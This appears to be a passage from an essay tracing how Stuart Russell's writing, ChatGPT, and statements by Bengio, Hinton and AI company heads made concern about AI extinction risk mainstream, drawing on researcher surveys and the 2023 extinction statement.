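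Yoshua Bengio endorsed *Human Compatible* as essential reading for anyone who cares about the future and described its subject as "a fundamental challenge for humanity". He had already doubted LeCun's safeguards in the 2019 Facebook debate. So he accepted much of the argument when the book came out, but he did not start campaigning. His estimate of the time available changed in 2023. He told the Senate, at the same hearing as Russell, that he had once expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, and that progress in generative AI had cut this to between a few years and a couple of decades.

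Bengio's history suggests that Russell's book and ChatGPT had different effects. A reader can agree that machines with the wrong objective would be dangerous and still leave the problem to the next generation, as most of the researchers in the surveys seem to have done. The new systems made the problem seem urgent to Bengio, but he could respond within months partly because he had already worked through the argument and the objections to it.

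### The textbook and the journals

Russell's textbook changed over 25 years. The 1995 edition left open what would follow if AI succeeded, and the third edition introduced Friendly AI. In the preface to the fourth edition (2020), Russell and Norvig explain that they used to define the goal of AI as building systems that maximise an objective supplied by their designers, but no longer assume that the machine knows the objective. Later chapters introduce assistance games and machines that defer to people.

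Russell could redefine AI in the textbook from which most students learn it, which few campaigners are in a position to do. But the new edition is weak evidence that others accepted his view, because he wrote it himself. Lecturers' decisions to use the book are more independent evidence, and they seem not to have minded the change, since the number of universities using it has continued to rise. However, lecturers can adopt the book and skip the parts about safety, and most of its chapters still teach students to optimise an objective that somebody has already written down.

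Leading journals also began to publish warnings about AI risk. In May 2024 *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which called on governments and companies to prepare for dangerous systems. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton headed its list of 25 authors, which included the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman. Russell was also an author, as were Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, who had written the first paper on assistance games with him.

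By April 2024 it no longer took courage to say that AI safety mattered, but comparatively few researchers were working on it. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, published that month, argued that the safety research in President Biden's executive order, including a new government institute, fell far short of the industry's spending on larger models.

### ChatGPT, Hinton and the company heads

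For the public and for governments, 2023 looks like a much sharper turning point than 2014, 2019 or 2021. ChatGPT gave ordinary people a machine they could talk to. The pause letter appeared in March. Hinton left Google in May to speak freely, and told reporters he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Like Bengio, he pointed to what the new systems could do.

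At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the extinction statement, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. Russell signed too, but newspapers covered it because the builders of the technology were warning about their own product, a kind of evidence that no outside critic, however distinguished, can supply. Governments then moved quickly, with an American executive order in October and the British summit in November.

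Russell's advocacy probably would not have made concern about AI respectable without ChatGPT. His Reith Lectures reached a large audience in 2021, but no government called a summit on AI risk. He contributed a worked-out argument that people could use when they suddenly wanted one. The Senate subcommittee invited him because of events, and he arrived with a vocabulary, several years of technical research and a list of proposed rules.

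The rationalists influenced the company heads at least as much as Russell did. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, a few months after Russell's first article, and Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Both men took the risk seriously before *Human Compatible* existed, and they set up or ran companies partly because of that concern. Most researchers ignored Yudkowsky, but he reached the people who would matter most. Much of the process that made AI risk respectable took place outside universities.

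In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. Three years earlier, no leading laboratory had observed a six-month pause. Their call is the strongest sign yet that the concern has become accepted, because they run the companies that would have to slow down. Russell can claim little direct credit for the call, which he criticised because he wanted certification instead. The company heads also had their own reasons, since a slowdown that applies to everybody hurts each company less than slowing down alone.

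### Was it softened?

Zack Davis had complained that Russell won allies with examples chosen for their appeal. If so, the idea that became respectable may have been weaker than the one that alarmed Yudkowsky. Alexander had noticed how mild Russell's case sounded years before the book, when he called the paragraph in the survey the standard argument of Bostrom and Yudkowsky "framed in a very normal-sounding and non-threatening way".

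Part of that mildness came from the editing. The excerpt ends with Midas and calls the likely outcome "highly undesirable", but AI Impacts left out Russell's warning that such a machine could have an irreversible effect on humanity. The researchers who called the problem very important were therefore judging an argument about bad objectives, and their answers don't show that they expected extinction.

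But when the same people were asked bluntly, between 41 and 51 per cent of the 2023 respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. That makes it hard to argue that researchers agreed with Russell only because he had hidden the frightening part. Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9 per cent, against 5 per cent among those who had thought about it little. Grace and her colleagues warn against reading too much into such differences, since some people may think about AI more because they are already worried.

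There is better evidence that researchers care most about the harms Russell began with. When Grace and colleagues asked about eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, 86 per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information, for instance through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79 per cent thought the same of the manipulation of public opinion. A catastrophe caused by a powerful system whose goals people had not set correctly came seventh when the scenarios were ranked by extreme concern, behind biased systems and economic inequality. Researchers could have got these priorities from the news rather than from Russell. But if he hoped that readers who began by worrying about news feeds would go on to worry about superintelligence, many seem not to have gone that far.

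A reader of the pilot study raised the same worry about its results, writing that gentle introductions may persuade more people but then send them to work on problems that have little to do with survival. Russell wrote in the preface to *Human Compatible* that the book's purpose was to explain why superintelligence "might be the last event in human history", but readers could pass over that sentence and go on to his examples about robots and coffee. He began to talk about extinction at length only after 2023, when Hinton, Bengio and the heads of AI companies had signed a statement about it. By then their reputations protected him at least as much as his had ever protected the rationalists.
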